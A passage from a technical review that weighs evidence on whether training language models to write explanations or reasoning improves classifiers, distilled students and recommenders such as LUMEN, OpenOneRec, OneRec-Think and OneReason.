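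Other short lists of words worked less well. On QuaRel, words that crowd workers picked as important gave smaller gains than the gradient-selected tokens (67.06% compared with 71.26% for GPT-2). Lists of the 15 words closest in meaning to the correct answer gave essentially no gain on any dataset. A fixed run of filler tokens before the answer helped GPT-2 somewhat, up to about 11 tokens, but never as much as an explanation did.

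The useful part of an explanation thus seems to be the words that connect the question to its answer. Learning to predict these words after the answer pushes the model to represent the facts that the answer depends on, and it can use those representations to pick the answer before writing any explanation. This also fits the drop in accuracy that Ross and colleagues saw when they swapped explanations between examples, since swapping, unlike scrambling, removes these words from the right example.

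### How much of the gain is regularization?

A second possible benefit is regularization, which is any change to training that makes a model less likely to memorise accidental patterns in its training data. Having to predict extra text might do this, largely regardless of the text's content, because the model can't devote all its updates to fitting the labels.

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, tested this with tighter controls. They used about 29,000 labeled prompts to train a 400-million-parameter language model to judge whether a user's prompt is safe. The model learned to give either the verdict alone or the verdict followed by a one-sentence reason. A larger model wrote the reasons after seeing the prompts and their labels. The researchers then replaced the reasons with other text. The scores are for models trained with LoRA and show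 balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts.

| Text after the verdict | Balanced accuracy | Share of the gain kept | Harmless prompts flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | – | 66.0% |
| The same fixed sentence every time | 78.2 | None | 58.1% |
| A reason written for any other prompt | 80.3 | 42% | 44.3% |
| A reason written for another prompt with the same label | 81.1 | 60% | 40.7% |
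| The prompt's own reason | 82.7 | 100% | 29.1% |

Each score is an average over 9 to 15 training runs. The four-point gain from real reasons has a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 5.4 points, so it is well established for these settings. The last column shows results on a separate set of prompts chosen to look harmful but be harmless. The improvement on those prompts was large, but it varied a lot between runs.

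The fixed sentence was as long as an average reason but gave no gain, so length alone doesn't help. The model learned that sentence within a few hundred steps, after which the sentence added almost nothing to the loss. Borrowed reasons stayed unpredictable to the end of training and kept about half the gain. That half seems to come from regularization or from general vocabulary about what makes a prompt unsafe, and the rest depends on the reason fitting the prompt. Oddly, borrowed explanations hurt in the experiment by Ross and colleagues, but those models had only 1,000 training examples, and reasons in a narrow field like prompt safety are probably more alike.

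Alderete and colleagues also point out that their baseline may be too low. When they halved the learning rate, the verdict-only model improved by 1.67 points. They did not retrain the explaining model at that rate. If its score had stayed the same, the gain from explaining would shrink to about 2.3 points. With full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, explaining added only 1.3 points, and the confidence interval just reached zero.

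The largest set of gains comes from a study at Amazon. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with LoRA to score conversations on how natural, comprehensive and on-topic the replies were. They used six datasets, each with 10,000 conversations for training and 5,000 for testing. Other language models supplied the scores and the explanations. Models trained with explanations did better than models trained only on the scores in all 18 combinations of dataset and quality.

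That result is based on test loss on the scores, which depends on the probability the model gives to the reference score. Label-only models often began to overfit after the first pass through the data, so their test loss rose, while the loss of the explaining models stayed flat. Part of the advantage may therefore come from regularization, and a developer might get that part more easily by stopping label-only training earlier.

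Reduced overfitting can't explain the whole advantage, because Shah and colleagues also report errors after a single pass, before most of the overfitting. When they tested each model on the dataset it had trained on, explanations lowered the mean squared error in 17 of the 18 combinations, by about a fifth on average, and left it unchanged in the other. The mean absolute error fell in 17 and rose slightly in one. The models trained with explanations also did better on 500 conversations scored by people. This test matters because a student could score well on model-produced labels just by copying the quirks of the models that produced them. Shah and colleagues do not report classification accuracy, so their results can't be compared directly with the percentages from other experiments.

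They also don't state whether the explanation came before or after the score. If it came first and the models were given the reference explanation during testing, the score would be easier to predict, and that alone would lower the test loss. This is a serious gap in the test loss result, but it matters less for the error measures if the models had to produce their own output.

Shah and colleagues then replaced the explanations with random words, using naturalness scores and a mixture of all six datasets. Words drawn from the real explanations, in proportion to their frequency, reduced squared error about a third as much as the real explanations did, averaged over seven test sets. Drawing only from explanations with the same score made little difference. Random dictionary words helped less, and on three of the test sets they did the same as or slightly worse than no explanation. Dictionary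 words are at least as unpredictable as borrowed explanations, so it isn't enough for the text to be unpredictable; it also has to come from the right subject.

Models trained on only the first 25 to 50 words of each explanation did about as well as models trained on full explanations. Those first words usually summarise the verdict on the conversation.

### Cases where explaining lowered accuracy

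Explanations after the answer do not always help. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, trained Qwen1.5 chat models of several sizes on Chinese-language tasks such as topic classification and reading comprehension. They compared several ways of using the same explanations, averaging three training runs per model. As in the experiments of Wadhwa and colleagues, models did better with the explanation after the answer than before it, but with either order they scored below models trained only on the labels.

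| Training method | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 73.39 | 88.51 | 91.38 |
| Explanation before label | 61.25 | 80.02 | 87.03 |
| Explanation after label | 68.09 | 84.42 | 89.88 |
| Separate examples, one pooled loss | 70.47 | 86.98 | 90.99 |
| Separate examples, separate losses | 77.03 | 88.81 | 91.78 |

Explaining after the label lowers the smallest model's score by 5.3 points and the largest model's by 1.5. Shi, Bian and colleagues attribute the drop to long explanations, which make the label a small part of the training loss. The last two rows of the table are good evidence for this. Both methods give the model some examples with only a label as the target and others with only an explanation. The main difference is that one averages the loss over every token in the batch, while the other averages labels and explanations separately and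 adds the results. Averaging over every token lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 1.5 points, while averaging separately raised it by 0.3. For the smallest model, the first method lowered the score by 2.9 points and the second raised it by 3.6.

Results on the task with the longest explanations, reading comprehension that also needs common sense, fit this pattern. Explaining after the label lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 12 points on that task, but by only about two on the reading task with the shortest explanations. Short explanations, averaging about 35 tokens, may also be one reason that the student models of Wadhwa and colleagues and of Alderete and colleagues gained accuracy. The type of question may matter too, since labeling a topic or a stance often takes only a few key phrases, which leaves less for an explanation to add.

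Training a model to explain before it answers hurts performance more, and more consistently, than training it to explain afterward. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to predict from a person's medical history whether they would develop dementia within five years. They scored the models by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random person who develops the disease than to a random person who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

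Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.782 when trained on labels only, 0.738 when trained with an explanation before the label, and 0.814 with the same explanation after the label. Qwen3-8B scored 0.771, 0.676 and 0.788. The test set had only 853 people, so the small advantage of label-first over label-only training could be chance. There is much stronger evidence that explaining first lowers scores. Across a sweep of 504 configurations, label-only models averaged 0.734, while models that wrote a free-form explanation first averaged 0.604. The best of these explanation-first models scored 0.698, below the median label-only model.

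Su and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from how the teacher wrote the training explanations. The teacher was given the outcome, so it selected the facts in the record that fit. A student that explains first has to write the same kind of text without being given the outcome, and it can write a persuasive explanation for the wrong one, since many people who never develop dementia also have risk factors for it. Poor explanations don't seem to be the cause, since a clinical expert rated a sample of them as accurate. Putting five worked examples with explanations in the prompt of an untrained model also raised its average score from 0.552 to 0.648.

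The teachers in the experiments of Wadhwa and colleagues and of Shi, Bian and colleagues were also given the correct answer before writing their explanations. All three comparisons of order therefore put explanation-first training at the same disadvantage. They are good evidence against putting the explanation first when it was written to justify a known answer, but weaker evidence against training on reasoning that a teacher used to find the answer.

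### Students compared with their own earlier scores

Two of these studies also report the model's score before training, and every kind of training easily improved on it. The 7-billion-parameter model of Shi, Bian and colleagues averaged 62.87% before training and 84.42% after learning to explain its labels. The Mistral model that Shah and colleagues started from made far larger errors than any of its fine-tuned versions. Both models started out poor at their tasks, so almost any relevant training would have improved them.

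Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, studied students that were already good before this training. The capacity gap is the observation that a small student sometimes learns less from a very strong teacher than from a weaker one. Earlier work on it compared students only with one another after training. Kajitsuka and colleagues reran those experiments and also compared the students' scores before and after training. The students were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, already tuned to follow instructions. They trained on about 5,000 maths problems with solutions that the teachers had worked out themselves. Most of the students scored lower on five maths benchmarks after training than before.

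The number of weight updates seems to matter. Training a 7-billion-parameter student with batches ten times larger, and so with a tenth as many updates, reduced the damage. Another group had reported that mixing solutions from two teachers protects small students, but their mixed training made only a tenth as many updates as the training they compared it with. When Kajitsuka and colleagues matched the number of updates, a single strong teacher did as well or better.

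Training on a teacher's reasoning worked better when the student had more to learn. Kajitsuka and colleagues used 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles, on which the teachers had outscored the students by more than 30 points on average. Most of the students improved, but on four or five of the tasks, depending on the pair of teachers, at least some did not. When one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students did as well as or better than the other's, largely because it supplied more correct solutions.

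On three tasks just below the 30-point threshold, results depended strongly on the student's starting accuracy. In multi-step arithmetic, the smallest student rose from 27% to between 58% and 89%, depending on the teacher, while the 7-billion-parameter student started at 95% and ended between 73% and 96%. On an object-counting task, the larger student fell from 82% to between 40% and 56%. Each figure comes from a single run on about 100 questions, so differences of a few points are not meaningful, but a fall of 26 points or more is far too large to be explained by the choice of test questions.

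These students wrote their reasoning first and then answered, both before and after training, so the drops come from changes to the weights rather than a change of format. It is less clear whether the reasoning itself did the harm. Kajitsuka and colleagues did not train any students on the same problems with only the answers, and further training on a narrow set of problems might have damaged a well-tuned model either way.

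## Google's LUMEN: one model that recommends and writes narratives

Recommenders have a harder original task than the classifiers and small students because they have to pick one product out of tens of thousands. The text they then write can also be much longer than a one-sentence reason. LUMEN, a model from Google Research, recommends a product and then writes about it. It puts the right product in its top ten 12 to 27% less often than a specialised recommender. Its developers don't report results for a version trained only to recommend, so it is unknown how much of that gap comes from the writing.

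### The REGEN dataset

In *REGEN*, Su, Sayana and colleagues (2025) present LUMEN and the dataset they trained it on. They started from a public collection of 233 million Amazon reviews and sorted each customer's reviews by date to get a sequence of purchases. They used two product categories. Office Products has 89,489 customers and 27,887 items, with about eight purchases per customer. Clothing, Shoes and Jewelry has 1.2 million customers and 376,847 items.

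Because reviews are not conversations, the researchers had another Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, write the missing parts. From a customer's purchases and reviews, it wrote reasons for a purchase and summaries of the customer's tastes, each in short and detailed versions, as well as an endorsement (a personalised sales pitch). For one tote bag, the short purchase reason is 14 words and the endorsement is 91.

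The purchase reasons do not explain how any recommender chose an item. Gemini was given the customer's purchase and their later review of it. The detailed reason for the tote bag mentions that the bag turned out smaller than expected, which is information no recommender could have had beforehand. For endorsements, the researchers withheld that last review. In both cases, LUMEN learns to write plausible text about the item, and nothing in the training ties that text to the computation that picked the item.

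Gemini also wrote critiques, short requests that steer the recommender from one item to the next, such as asking for a black pen instead of a red one. It wrote them only for consecutive purchases that were closely related, which make up 17.6% of consecutive pairs in Office Products. Gemini saw both items when it wrote a critique, so the critique is a strong hint about the right answer. In one test case, the next purchase is a 0.5 mm pen refill and the critique is "0.5mm, not 0.7mm".

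### How LUMEN produces an item and then a text

LUMEN starts from Gemma 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters that outputs only text. Su, Sayana and colleagues added a second vocabulary with one token for each item in the catalogue. Each item token has its own embedding, a list of numbers that represents the item. These embeddings start random, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the model's weights.

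The prompt lists the customer's purchases in order. Each entry contains the item token, the product's title, category, description and price, the customer's rating and review, and any critique. The prompt ends with a request for the next purchase and one kind of narrative. LUMEN first generates a marker that an item comes next. The decoder then switches to the item vocabulary, and the model assigns a probability to every item and outputs one item token. The decoder then switches back to the text vocabulary, and the model writes the narrative one token at a time, with the chosen item in its context.

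LUMEN uses an answer-first format, generating the item before the narrative, whereas some recommenders reason in words before choosing an item. In a blog post also titled *REGEN*, Sayana and Pham (2025) call LUMEN's lower recommendation scores unsurprising because it is hard to generate both the item and the narrative in a single pass. But since the item comes first, writing the narrative can lower recommendation accuracy only through training, where the two tasks share weights and the single item token is a small part of the loss.

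### The two-part system and the Office Products results

Su, Sayana and colleagues compared LUMEN with a system in which a recommender called FLARE picks the item and a separately trained Gemma 2B writes the narrative.

The recommender, FLARE (Hebert, Sayana and colleagues, 2024), extends BERT4Rec, an earlier model that learns by filling in hidden items in a purchase sequence. BERT4Rec represents each item only by an ID. FLARE adds the product's description, which it processes with a language model whose weights stay fixed. FLARE doesn't generate text, so the second model's narratives don't affect its recommendation scores.

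On Office Products, FLARE's Recall@10 is 0.124, meaning the customer's actual next purchase is among its top ten recommendations 12.4% of the time. With critiques in the input, Recall@10 rises to 0.1402. The table shows LUMEN's score for each kind of narrative and the percentage by which it falls below FLARE's.

| Narrative that LUMEN also writes | Recall@10, no critiques | Below FLARE | Recall@10, with critiques | Below FLARE |
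|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short purchase reason | 0.098 | 21% | 0.123 | 12% |
| Detailed purchase reason | 0.091 | 27% | 0.122 | 13% |
| Endorsement | 0.10 | 19% | 0.124 | 12% |
| Short customer summary | 0.10 | 19% | 0.117 | 17% |
| Detailed customer summary | 0.098 | 21% | 0.122 | 13% |

Su, Sayana and colleagues write that Recall@10 for the joint task is within 10 to 15% of the sequential recommender's. That holds for four of the five results with critiques. Without critiques, every gap is larger than 15%, and the largest is nearly 30%. They report no LUMEN results for the much larger Clothing catalogue.

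The gaps in the table are too large to be explained by the choice of test customers. With one held-out purchase for each of 89,489 customers, the standard error of a Recall@10 near 0.1 is about 0.001, and the smallest gap is 0.016. The paper gives only one figure per setting, so we can't tell how much the results vary between training runs.

### Why the gap is not the cost of writing

FLARE and LUMEN differ in almost every respect, and several of the differences could produce a gap without any narrative.

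One is how the model represents items. LUMEN has to learn 27,887 item embeddings from scratch, with an average of about 25 purchases per item. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendation as Language Processing (RLP)*, tested a similar choice in P5, an earlier recommender built on a language model. P5 normally writes an item's number as ordinary text, so item 7391 becomes several tokens already in the model's vocabulary. When the researchers gave every user and item its own new token instead, recommendation got much worse, while the explanations got slightly better. They concluded that the model could not train so many new embeddings well. LUMEN is far larger than P5 and has the product descriptions in its prompt, so the problem may be smaller for LUMEN.

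Changing how a recommender outputs an item can also reduce its accuracy. Yan (2025), in *Training an LLM-RecSys Hybrid for Steerable Recs with Semantic IDs*, trained two versions of a small recommender on video game purchases. One scored candidate items directly, and the other generated a semantic ID, a sequence of four special tokens that stands for one item. The right item appeared in the top ten in 28.1% of cases for the first version and 20.2% for the second, a relative drop of 28%, though neither version wrote any text. LUMEN's task is easier because it needs only one token per item, but the experiment shows that a gap as large as LUMEN's can arise without explanations. Yan also trained an 8-billion-parameter language model that recommends games and explains its choices, but did not compare it with a version that only recommends.

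Tuning may matter even more. Hebert and colleagues obtained FLARE's scores by searching over model size, learning rate, batch size and other settings for each dataset. Su, Sayana and colleagues did only basic tuning in the REGEN experiments and acknowledge that more could improve the results. With better settings alone, Hebert and colleagues raised BERT4Rec's Recall@10 on Office Products from the 0.0709 reported in earlier work to 0.1172, a 65% improvement. LUMEN would need to improve by 24 to 36% to match FLARE without critiques.

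FLARE and LUMEN may also have been tested on different sets of customers. FLARE's three scores without critiques match those in the 2024 paper to every printed digit, so the researchers may have carried them over. The 2024 paper lists 44,736 Office customers instead of 89,489.

LUMEN's own results give little sign that narratives are the problem. LUMEN does as well when it also writes endorsements, which are among the longest narratives, as when it writes any other kind, both with and without critiques. If long text crowded the item out of the training loss, it should do worst with endorsements. The lowest score comes with the detailed purchase reason when there are no critiques, but with the short customer summary when there are. This shift looks more like variation between training runs than a stable effect of what the model writes. These comparisons are weak evidence, because all five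 versions of LUMEN write something, and comparing them would not reveal a harm they all share.

The results with critiques support the same conclusion. Critiques raise FLARE's Recall@10 by 1.6 points and LUMEN's by 1.7 to 3.1 points, although LUMEN still has to write the same kinds of narrative. If writing narratives lowered LUMEN's recall by a fixed amount, the gap between the models would not shrink like this. It seems more likely that LUMEN uses plain-language hints well but is weaker at learning buying patterns from item sequences, which FLARE is designed to do.

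One result suggests that learning to write narratives could still make a model worse at recommending. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2024), in *CALRec*, trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model only to recommend. It generated the next product's title, category, brand and price as text, and a search algorithm matched that text to the catalogue. On Office Products it reached a Recall@10 of 0.1213, close to FLARE and about a fifth higher than LUMEN's best score without critiques. So a language model can match a specialised recommender when it has nothing else to write. But other differences may explain why it scored higher than LUMEN. It first trained on purchases from many other product categories, which improved its scores in the three categories where the researchers tested that step, and it never had to learn a new token for each item. The test also covered half of the Office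 customers. The result is a good reason to run the missing comparison, but it can't replace it.

### Scores for the text

The two-part system also wrote better narratives by the usual measures, but the test favored it because the researchers gave its writing component the item the customer actually bought instead of the one FLARE picked. FLARE ranks that item in its top ten only about one time in eight, so in real use the component would usually describe a different product. Su, Sayana and colleagues present the two-part system's scores as an upper bound.

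LUMEN had to write about the item it chose. Without critiques, its endorsements scored 0.742 for similarity in meaning to the reference texts, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.927 for the two-part system. For short customer summaries, LUMEN scored 0.849 and the two-part system scored 0.87. Summaries depend mostly on the customer's history, so choosing the wrong item affects them little. The larger gap for endorsements suggests that much of LUMEN's shortfall in writing comes from recommending the wrong items.

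The printed examples don't support Sayana and Pham's claim that LUMEN's real strength is coherence between the item and the text. The paper shows two customers, each with and without a critique, and in all four cases the endorsement names a different product from the one LUMEN recommended. For the pen refill, the critique led LUMEN to exactly the right item, but the endorsement promoted retractable pens. In another case, LUMEN correctly recommended a box of Sharpie 15001 markers and then praised the Sharpie 37001. Four examples are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the researchers chose them to illustrate the model.

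### P5 and the comparison that is still missing

The P5 experiments come closer to a proper control. P5 is a single T5-based model trained on five families of tasks: predicting ratings, predicting the next purchase, choosing from a list of candidates, writing explanations, and summarising or scoring reviews. Unlike LUMEN, it never recommends an item and explains it in the same output. Each training example belongs to one task, and the explanation task starts from a given user and item.

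Geng and colleagues trained a 61-million-parameter P5 model on beauty products with all five task families, then trained five more models on one family each. The model trained on all five recommended as well as or better than the models trained only to recommend, but its explanations and review summaries were worse than those of the specialised models.

That does not settle the question for LUMEN, because the researchers added several tasks at once. Some of them, such as choosing from a list of candidates, may have improved next-purchase predictions and hidden any harm from writing. P5's item numbers were also flawed. Rajput, Mehta and colleagues (2023) point out in *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* that many customers' purchases had consecutive numbers, so a test item could share tokens with the items before it and the model could partly guess the answer from the numbering.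 They reran P5 with random numbers to remove this leak. Both sides of P5's own comparison benefited from the leak, which could have made them look more alike than they were.

To measure how training on narratives affects LUMEN's recommendations, researchers would need a label-only baseline, a second LUMEN whose training target stops after the item token. It would start from the same Gemma 2B and use the same item vocabulary, prompts and purchase sequences, with an equally thorough search for good settings. The researchers would need to choose checkpoints for both models by Recall@10, because the total loss mostly reflects the narrative. With several training runs of each model, the Office test set is large enough to reveal a relative drop of about 3%, provided results do not vary much between runs.

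A shop that already has a working recommender needs the before-training baseline instead. It would continue training its recommend-only model on items with narratives and compare Recall@10 before and after. Training another copy for the same number of extra steps on items alone would separate the effect of the narratives from the effect of longer training. If Recall@10 fell too far, the shop could keep its original recommender and have a separate model write the narratives, as the two-part system does.

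## Recommenders that reason in words before choosing an item

Unlike LUMEN, some recommenders write the explanation first. They describe what a customer seems to want, then choose an item using that text. In matched comparisons, this has usually made the recommendations worse than recommending directly, in one case by almost half. It has helped when developers trained the model on reasoning that had led to the right item, but most of those gains are small.

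### Semantic IDs and OpenOneRec

Recommending items by title is awkward for a language model, because titles are long and the model can invent one that isn't in the catalogue. LUMEN avoids this by giving each product its own token, but that requires many new embeddings. A semantic ID represents each item with a few tokens from a set shared across items.

The *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025) describes a recommender from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that uses such IDs. The team embeds each item's description and clusters the embeddings into 8,192 groups. The number of an item's group becomes its first token. The team then subtracts the group's centre from the embedding and clusters the remainders into another 8,192 groups to get the second token. Repeating this step gives the third. The first token marks a broad kind of item, and the later ones narrow it down. The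 scheme adds only 24,576 tokens to the vocabulary but allows about 550 billion combinations. Similar items share their first tokens, so what the model learns about one can carry over to another.

If x is the user's history and s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the three tokens of an item, the model can recommend in two ways:

Thinking off: p(s₁ | x) · p(s₂ | x, s₁) · p(s₃ | x, s₁, s₂)

Thinking on: p(s₁ | x, c) · p(s₂ | x, c, s₁) · p(s₃ | x, c, s₁, s₂)

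Here c is a passage of reasoning that the model has just written. In both cases, a search procedure keeps the most probable partial IDs at each step and returns a ranked list of items.

OpenOneRec has versions with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Both are built on Qwen3, an open language model with a thinking mode that users turn on or off by adding a suffix to the prompt. The OneRec Team fine-tuned Qwen3 on recommendation tasks mixed with general reasoning problems. The recommendation examples did not teach the model to reason about recommendations, but it often did so coherently anyway. The team acknowledges that this reasoning improves results only in limited settings.

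### The same model with thinking on and off

In *Why Thinking Hurts*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the released OpenOneRec models in both modes on three sets of Kuaishou data: ad clicks, product clicks, and short-video views. The table gives Recall@10 multiplied by 100. The last column shows results with the researchers' proposed repair, described below.

| Data | Model size | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change | Repaired |
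|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ads | 1.7 billion | 2.96 | 2.00 | −32% | 3.17 |
| Ads | 8 billion | 3.93 | 2.08 | −47% | 4.04 |
| Products | 1.7 billion | 3.02 | 2.28 | −25% | 3.31 |
| Products | 8 billion | 3.78 | 2.61 | −31% | 3.90 |
| Videos | 1.7 billion | 2.04 | 2.00 | −2% | 2.10 |
| Videos | 8 billion | 2.01 | 2.00 | −1% | 2.04 |

Each dataset has more than 27,000 test users, so the standard error of a recall near 3% is at most about 0.1 points. The drops on ads and products are all 0.7 points or more, which is too large to be due to chance.

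According to the paper's summary, thinking lowers quality by up to 25%. The smaller model's drop on products matches that figure, but the other three drops on ads and products are larger. The researchers also suggest that reasoning distracts smaller models more easily, because the repair helps them more. But in their table, the larger, 8-billion-parameter model lost more quality on both ads and products.

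The video results are less reliable. With thinking on, the two models have identical scores to four decimal places on all four reported measures, which is almost certainly a table error. The researchers say OpenOneRec often fails to start thinking on video prompts, which could explain a small difference between modes, but not identical scores from two different models.

Both modes use the same weights, and turning thinking off restores the higher scores. The model has therefore learned to recommend well, and the text it writes before choosing an item lowers its scores at run time. This comparison can't show whether learning to reason also damaged the weights, because such damage would lower the scores in both modes.

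### Linguistic inertia

Zhang and colleagues call the cause linguistic inertia. They argue that when text comes between the history and the answer, the model relies more on that text and less on the item tokens in the history.

Their evidence comes from the smaller model, on 300 test cases each for products and ads. When a transformer predicts a token, it spreads its attention over the earlier tokens in weights that add up to one. The researchers measured the share that went to item tokens in the last layer just before the model chose an item. Thinking reduced this share by 9.6% on products and 15.5% on ads, and the share fell further as the reasoning got longer. When they cut the reasoning to 32 tokens, the share on products returned to its level with thinking off.

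They also looked at the logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities, for all 8,192 possible first tokens of the item's ID. They compared two differences:

δ = ℓ(y | x, c) − ℓ(y | x)

b = ℓ(y | c) − ℓ(y | x)

The researchers compared two differences in the model's scores. The first is the change when the model adds reasoning to the history, and the second is the difference between seeing only the reasoning and seeing only the history. On products, the two had a correlation of 0.68, which the researchers take as a sign that the reasoning text dominates the decision.

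This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both differences subtract the same quantity, ℓ(y | x). If the three sets of scores were independent and had equal variance, that shared term alone would produce a correlation of 0.5. In a follow-up test, the researchers blanked out 90% of the item tokens in the history, and the correlation rose to 0.96. But a prompt with reasoning and an almost blank history is nearly the same as a prompt with reasoning alone, so the two differences were bound to converge.

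Blanking out the reasoning instead raised the correlation again, to 0.87, and attention to the history barely recovered. This is surprising, because removing words ought to weaken their influence. Either a long block of tokens distracts the model whatever it contains, as Zhang and colleagues believe, or this correlation is a poor measure of how much the text matters.

These tests also capped the reasoning at 256 tokens. The paper's timing estimates imply that a full passage is around 1,150 tokens, so the tests probably cut most passages off partway through.

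A simpler and more convincing measurement is how often thinking gave the correct token a worse rank. On ads, this happened in 59.4% of cases for the first token of the ID, 64.4% for the second and 68.8% for the third, and products showed the same trend. Written reasoning can identify a broad interest, such as phones or shooting games, but the exact items in the user's history are better evidence for choosing among thousands of similar items.

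### Shortening the reasoning and subtracting its influence

The repair changes how the model's output is used and leaves its weights alone. A separate 7-billion-parameter language model first condenses the reasoning into one sentence about the user's preference. OpenOneRec then scores the candidate items using the full history and that sentence. Next it scores them again from a history with many of the item tokens blanked out, along with new reasoning that it writes from the damaged history. High scores in this second round mostly reflect the pull of the text. After putting both sets of scores on a common scale, the researchers compute

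S(y) = z_full(y) − α · z_damaged(y)

where α is a number tuned on validation data. An item does well if the full history supports it and the text alone does not.

The repaired models scored higher than with thinking off on every dataset, by between 1% and 10% in Recall@10. In tests on the smaller model, the condensed sentence accounted for much of the improvement. On the ads dataset, Recall@5 was 1.14 with thinking on and 1.78 with it off. It rose to 1.83 with the condensed sentence alone and 1.91 when the subtraction was added. Asking the model for shorter reasoning instead gave 1.77 even with the subtraction, about the same as with thinking off.

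That supports the idea that long text is harmful, but it doesn't show that reasoning is worth having. The researchers didn't try the subtraction on a model that doesn't think at all, which might gain as much. The repair is also slow. For the smaller model on products, they estimate 3.1 seconds with thinking off, 26.1 with thinking on and 31.0 with the repair.

### OneRec-Think

An earlier Kuaishou recommender, *OneRec-Think* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), seemed to show that reasoning helps. It learned to reason over three stages of training.

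The first stage, alignment, teaches the model what the item tokens mean. The researchers froze the language model and trained only the new tokens' embeddings, on user profiles that mix item tokens with ordinary text. They then trained the model to predict the next item and to describe items from their tokens, and included some general text in the training data.

The second stage teaches the model to reason. For each user, the researchers found the ten items in the user's history most similar to the item the user chose next. They showed these ten to the model and had it explain why such a user would choose the next item. They then trained the model to write that explanation, followed by the item, when given the user's full, cluttered history. As in several of the distillation experiments, the model that wrote the training explanations had already been shown the answer.

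The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 passages of reasoning for a user and searches for 32 items after each one. The reward for a passage depends on how many tokens of the correct item's ID appear in the closest match among its 32 items. Partial credit is useful because exact matches are rare, and the model would learn nothing if every passage scored zero.

On Amazon beauty products, a model trained only on item sequences had a Recall@10 of 0.0654. Alignment raised it to 0.0735, and the reasoning stages raised it another 7.6%, to 0.0791. That last gain is the evidence for reasoning, but it also includes the effect of reinforcement learning, which could improve the model without any reasoning by rewarding correct items. The ablation doesn't include a model trained with those rewards but without reasoning, or the final model with thinking off. The histories in the public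 data were also too short to support free-form reasoning, so the researchers substituted a hand-made chain of product categories.

Liu and colleagues also tested the system in Kuaishou's app, on 1.29% of traffic for a week. Time spent in the app rose by 0.159%, which is substantial for such a test. The full model was too slow to run live, so it reasoned in advance and stored the first two tokens of promising item IDs. A faster model then supplied the last token when the user opened the app. Because the test compared this new system with the existing one, the gain could come from the reasoning, the larger model, or better item tokens.

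Kuaishou's own OneRec Team later wrote in the *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) that the thinking mode of both OneRec-Think and OpenOneRec had shown no significant advantage over recommending directly.

### Imitated reasoning and reasoning selected for its results

*Implicit Reasoning for Large Language Model-based Generative Recommendation* (He, Collins and colleagues, 2026) includes the label-only comparison that OneRec-Think lacked. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the next beauty product from Amazon histories, then trained it further to write reasoning before its prediction. They used seven sources of reasoning, of which two were templates and five were written by Google's Gemini models. They measured performance with Hit@5, which equals Recall@5 here because each user has one next purchase.

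| Reasoning written before the item | Hit@5 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0533 | – |
| Template naming the item's category | 0.0492 | −8% |
| Longer template | 0.0425 | −20% |
| Free-form, smaller Gemini model | 0.0520 | −2% |
| Free-form, larger Gemini model | 0.0422 | −21% |
| Best of several, chosen by the recommender's own scores | 0.0526 | −1% |
| Best of several, chosen by the larger Gemini model | 0.0524 | −2% |
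| Required to follow a set format | 0.0449 | −16% |

All seven did worse than no reasoning. The smallest gaps could easily be due to chance, but the largest are a fifth of the score. A stronger teacher didn't help, since free-form reasoning from the larger Gemini model gave the worst result.

A further test suggests why good-looking reasoning helps so little here. When He and colleagues gave a trained model the reference reasoning for each test case, Hit@5 more than doubled, to 0.1165. When they deleted the correct item's category from that reasoning, Hit@5 fell to 0.0540, almost exactly the score without reasoning. Nearly all the benefit came from giving the model the correct item's category. The human explanations in the commonsense datasets leaked their answers in much the same way.

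The researchers also found that the model can interpret its item tokens only coarsely. After alignment, it could name the broadest category of a beauty product 98% of the time, but the full category only 7% of the time and the title never. Text based on such a coarse interpretation can't add much to the item tokens themselves. Liu and colleagues print two examples in which OneRec-Think gets a title right or nearly right from the tokens, but two selected examples are weak evidence of average performance.

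He et al. conclude that written reasoning helps only after reinforcement learning. The OneReason report has the best evidence on this because it tests the same model with thinking on and off after each stage of training. OneReason has 8 billion parameters and recommends short videos, products, ads and live streams. The table gives Recall@64 in percent.

| Items | Imitation, thinking off | Imitation, thinking on | Selected reasoning, thinking off | Selected reasoning, thinking on |
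|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short videos | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Products | 2.96 | 1.65 | 3.96 | 4.19 |
| Ads | 6.49 | 3.41 | 7.26 | 7.50 |
| Live streams | 15.52 | 14.32 | 18.17 | 18.35 |

In the first stage, the model learned to imitate a teacher's written reasoning. After this stage, thinking before choosing an item cut recall by about 45% on videos, products and ads, and by 8% on live streams. These losses are as large as the worst that Zhang and colleagues found, even though this model, unlike OpenOneRec, had been trained specifically to reason about recommendations.

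The OneRec Team then used reinforcement learning to train a specialist for each kind of item. They collected the specialists' reasoning, discarded passages that were low-quality or hadn't led to a correct item, and trained a single model on the rest, a method called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The resulting model did better with reasoning than without it on all four kinds of item, by 6% on products, 3% on ads, 1% on live streams and about 25% on videos, though the video gain was from a very low base.

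In one of the report's examples, a student watches a lot of one shooting game and has clicked once on an ad for another, Delta Force. He next chooses a video about Delta Force. The imitation model reasoned that he would want more of the first game. The later model reasoned that he liked tactical shooters in general, mentioned the ad, and predicted Delta Force.

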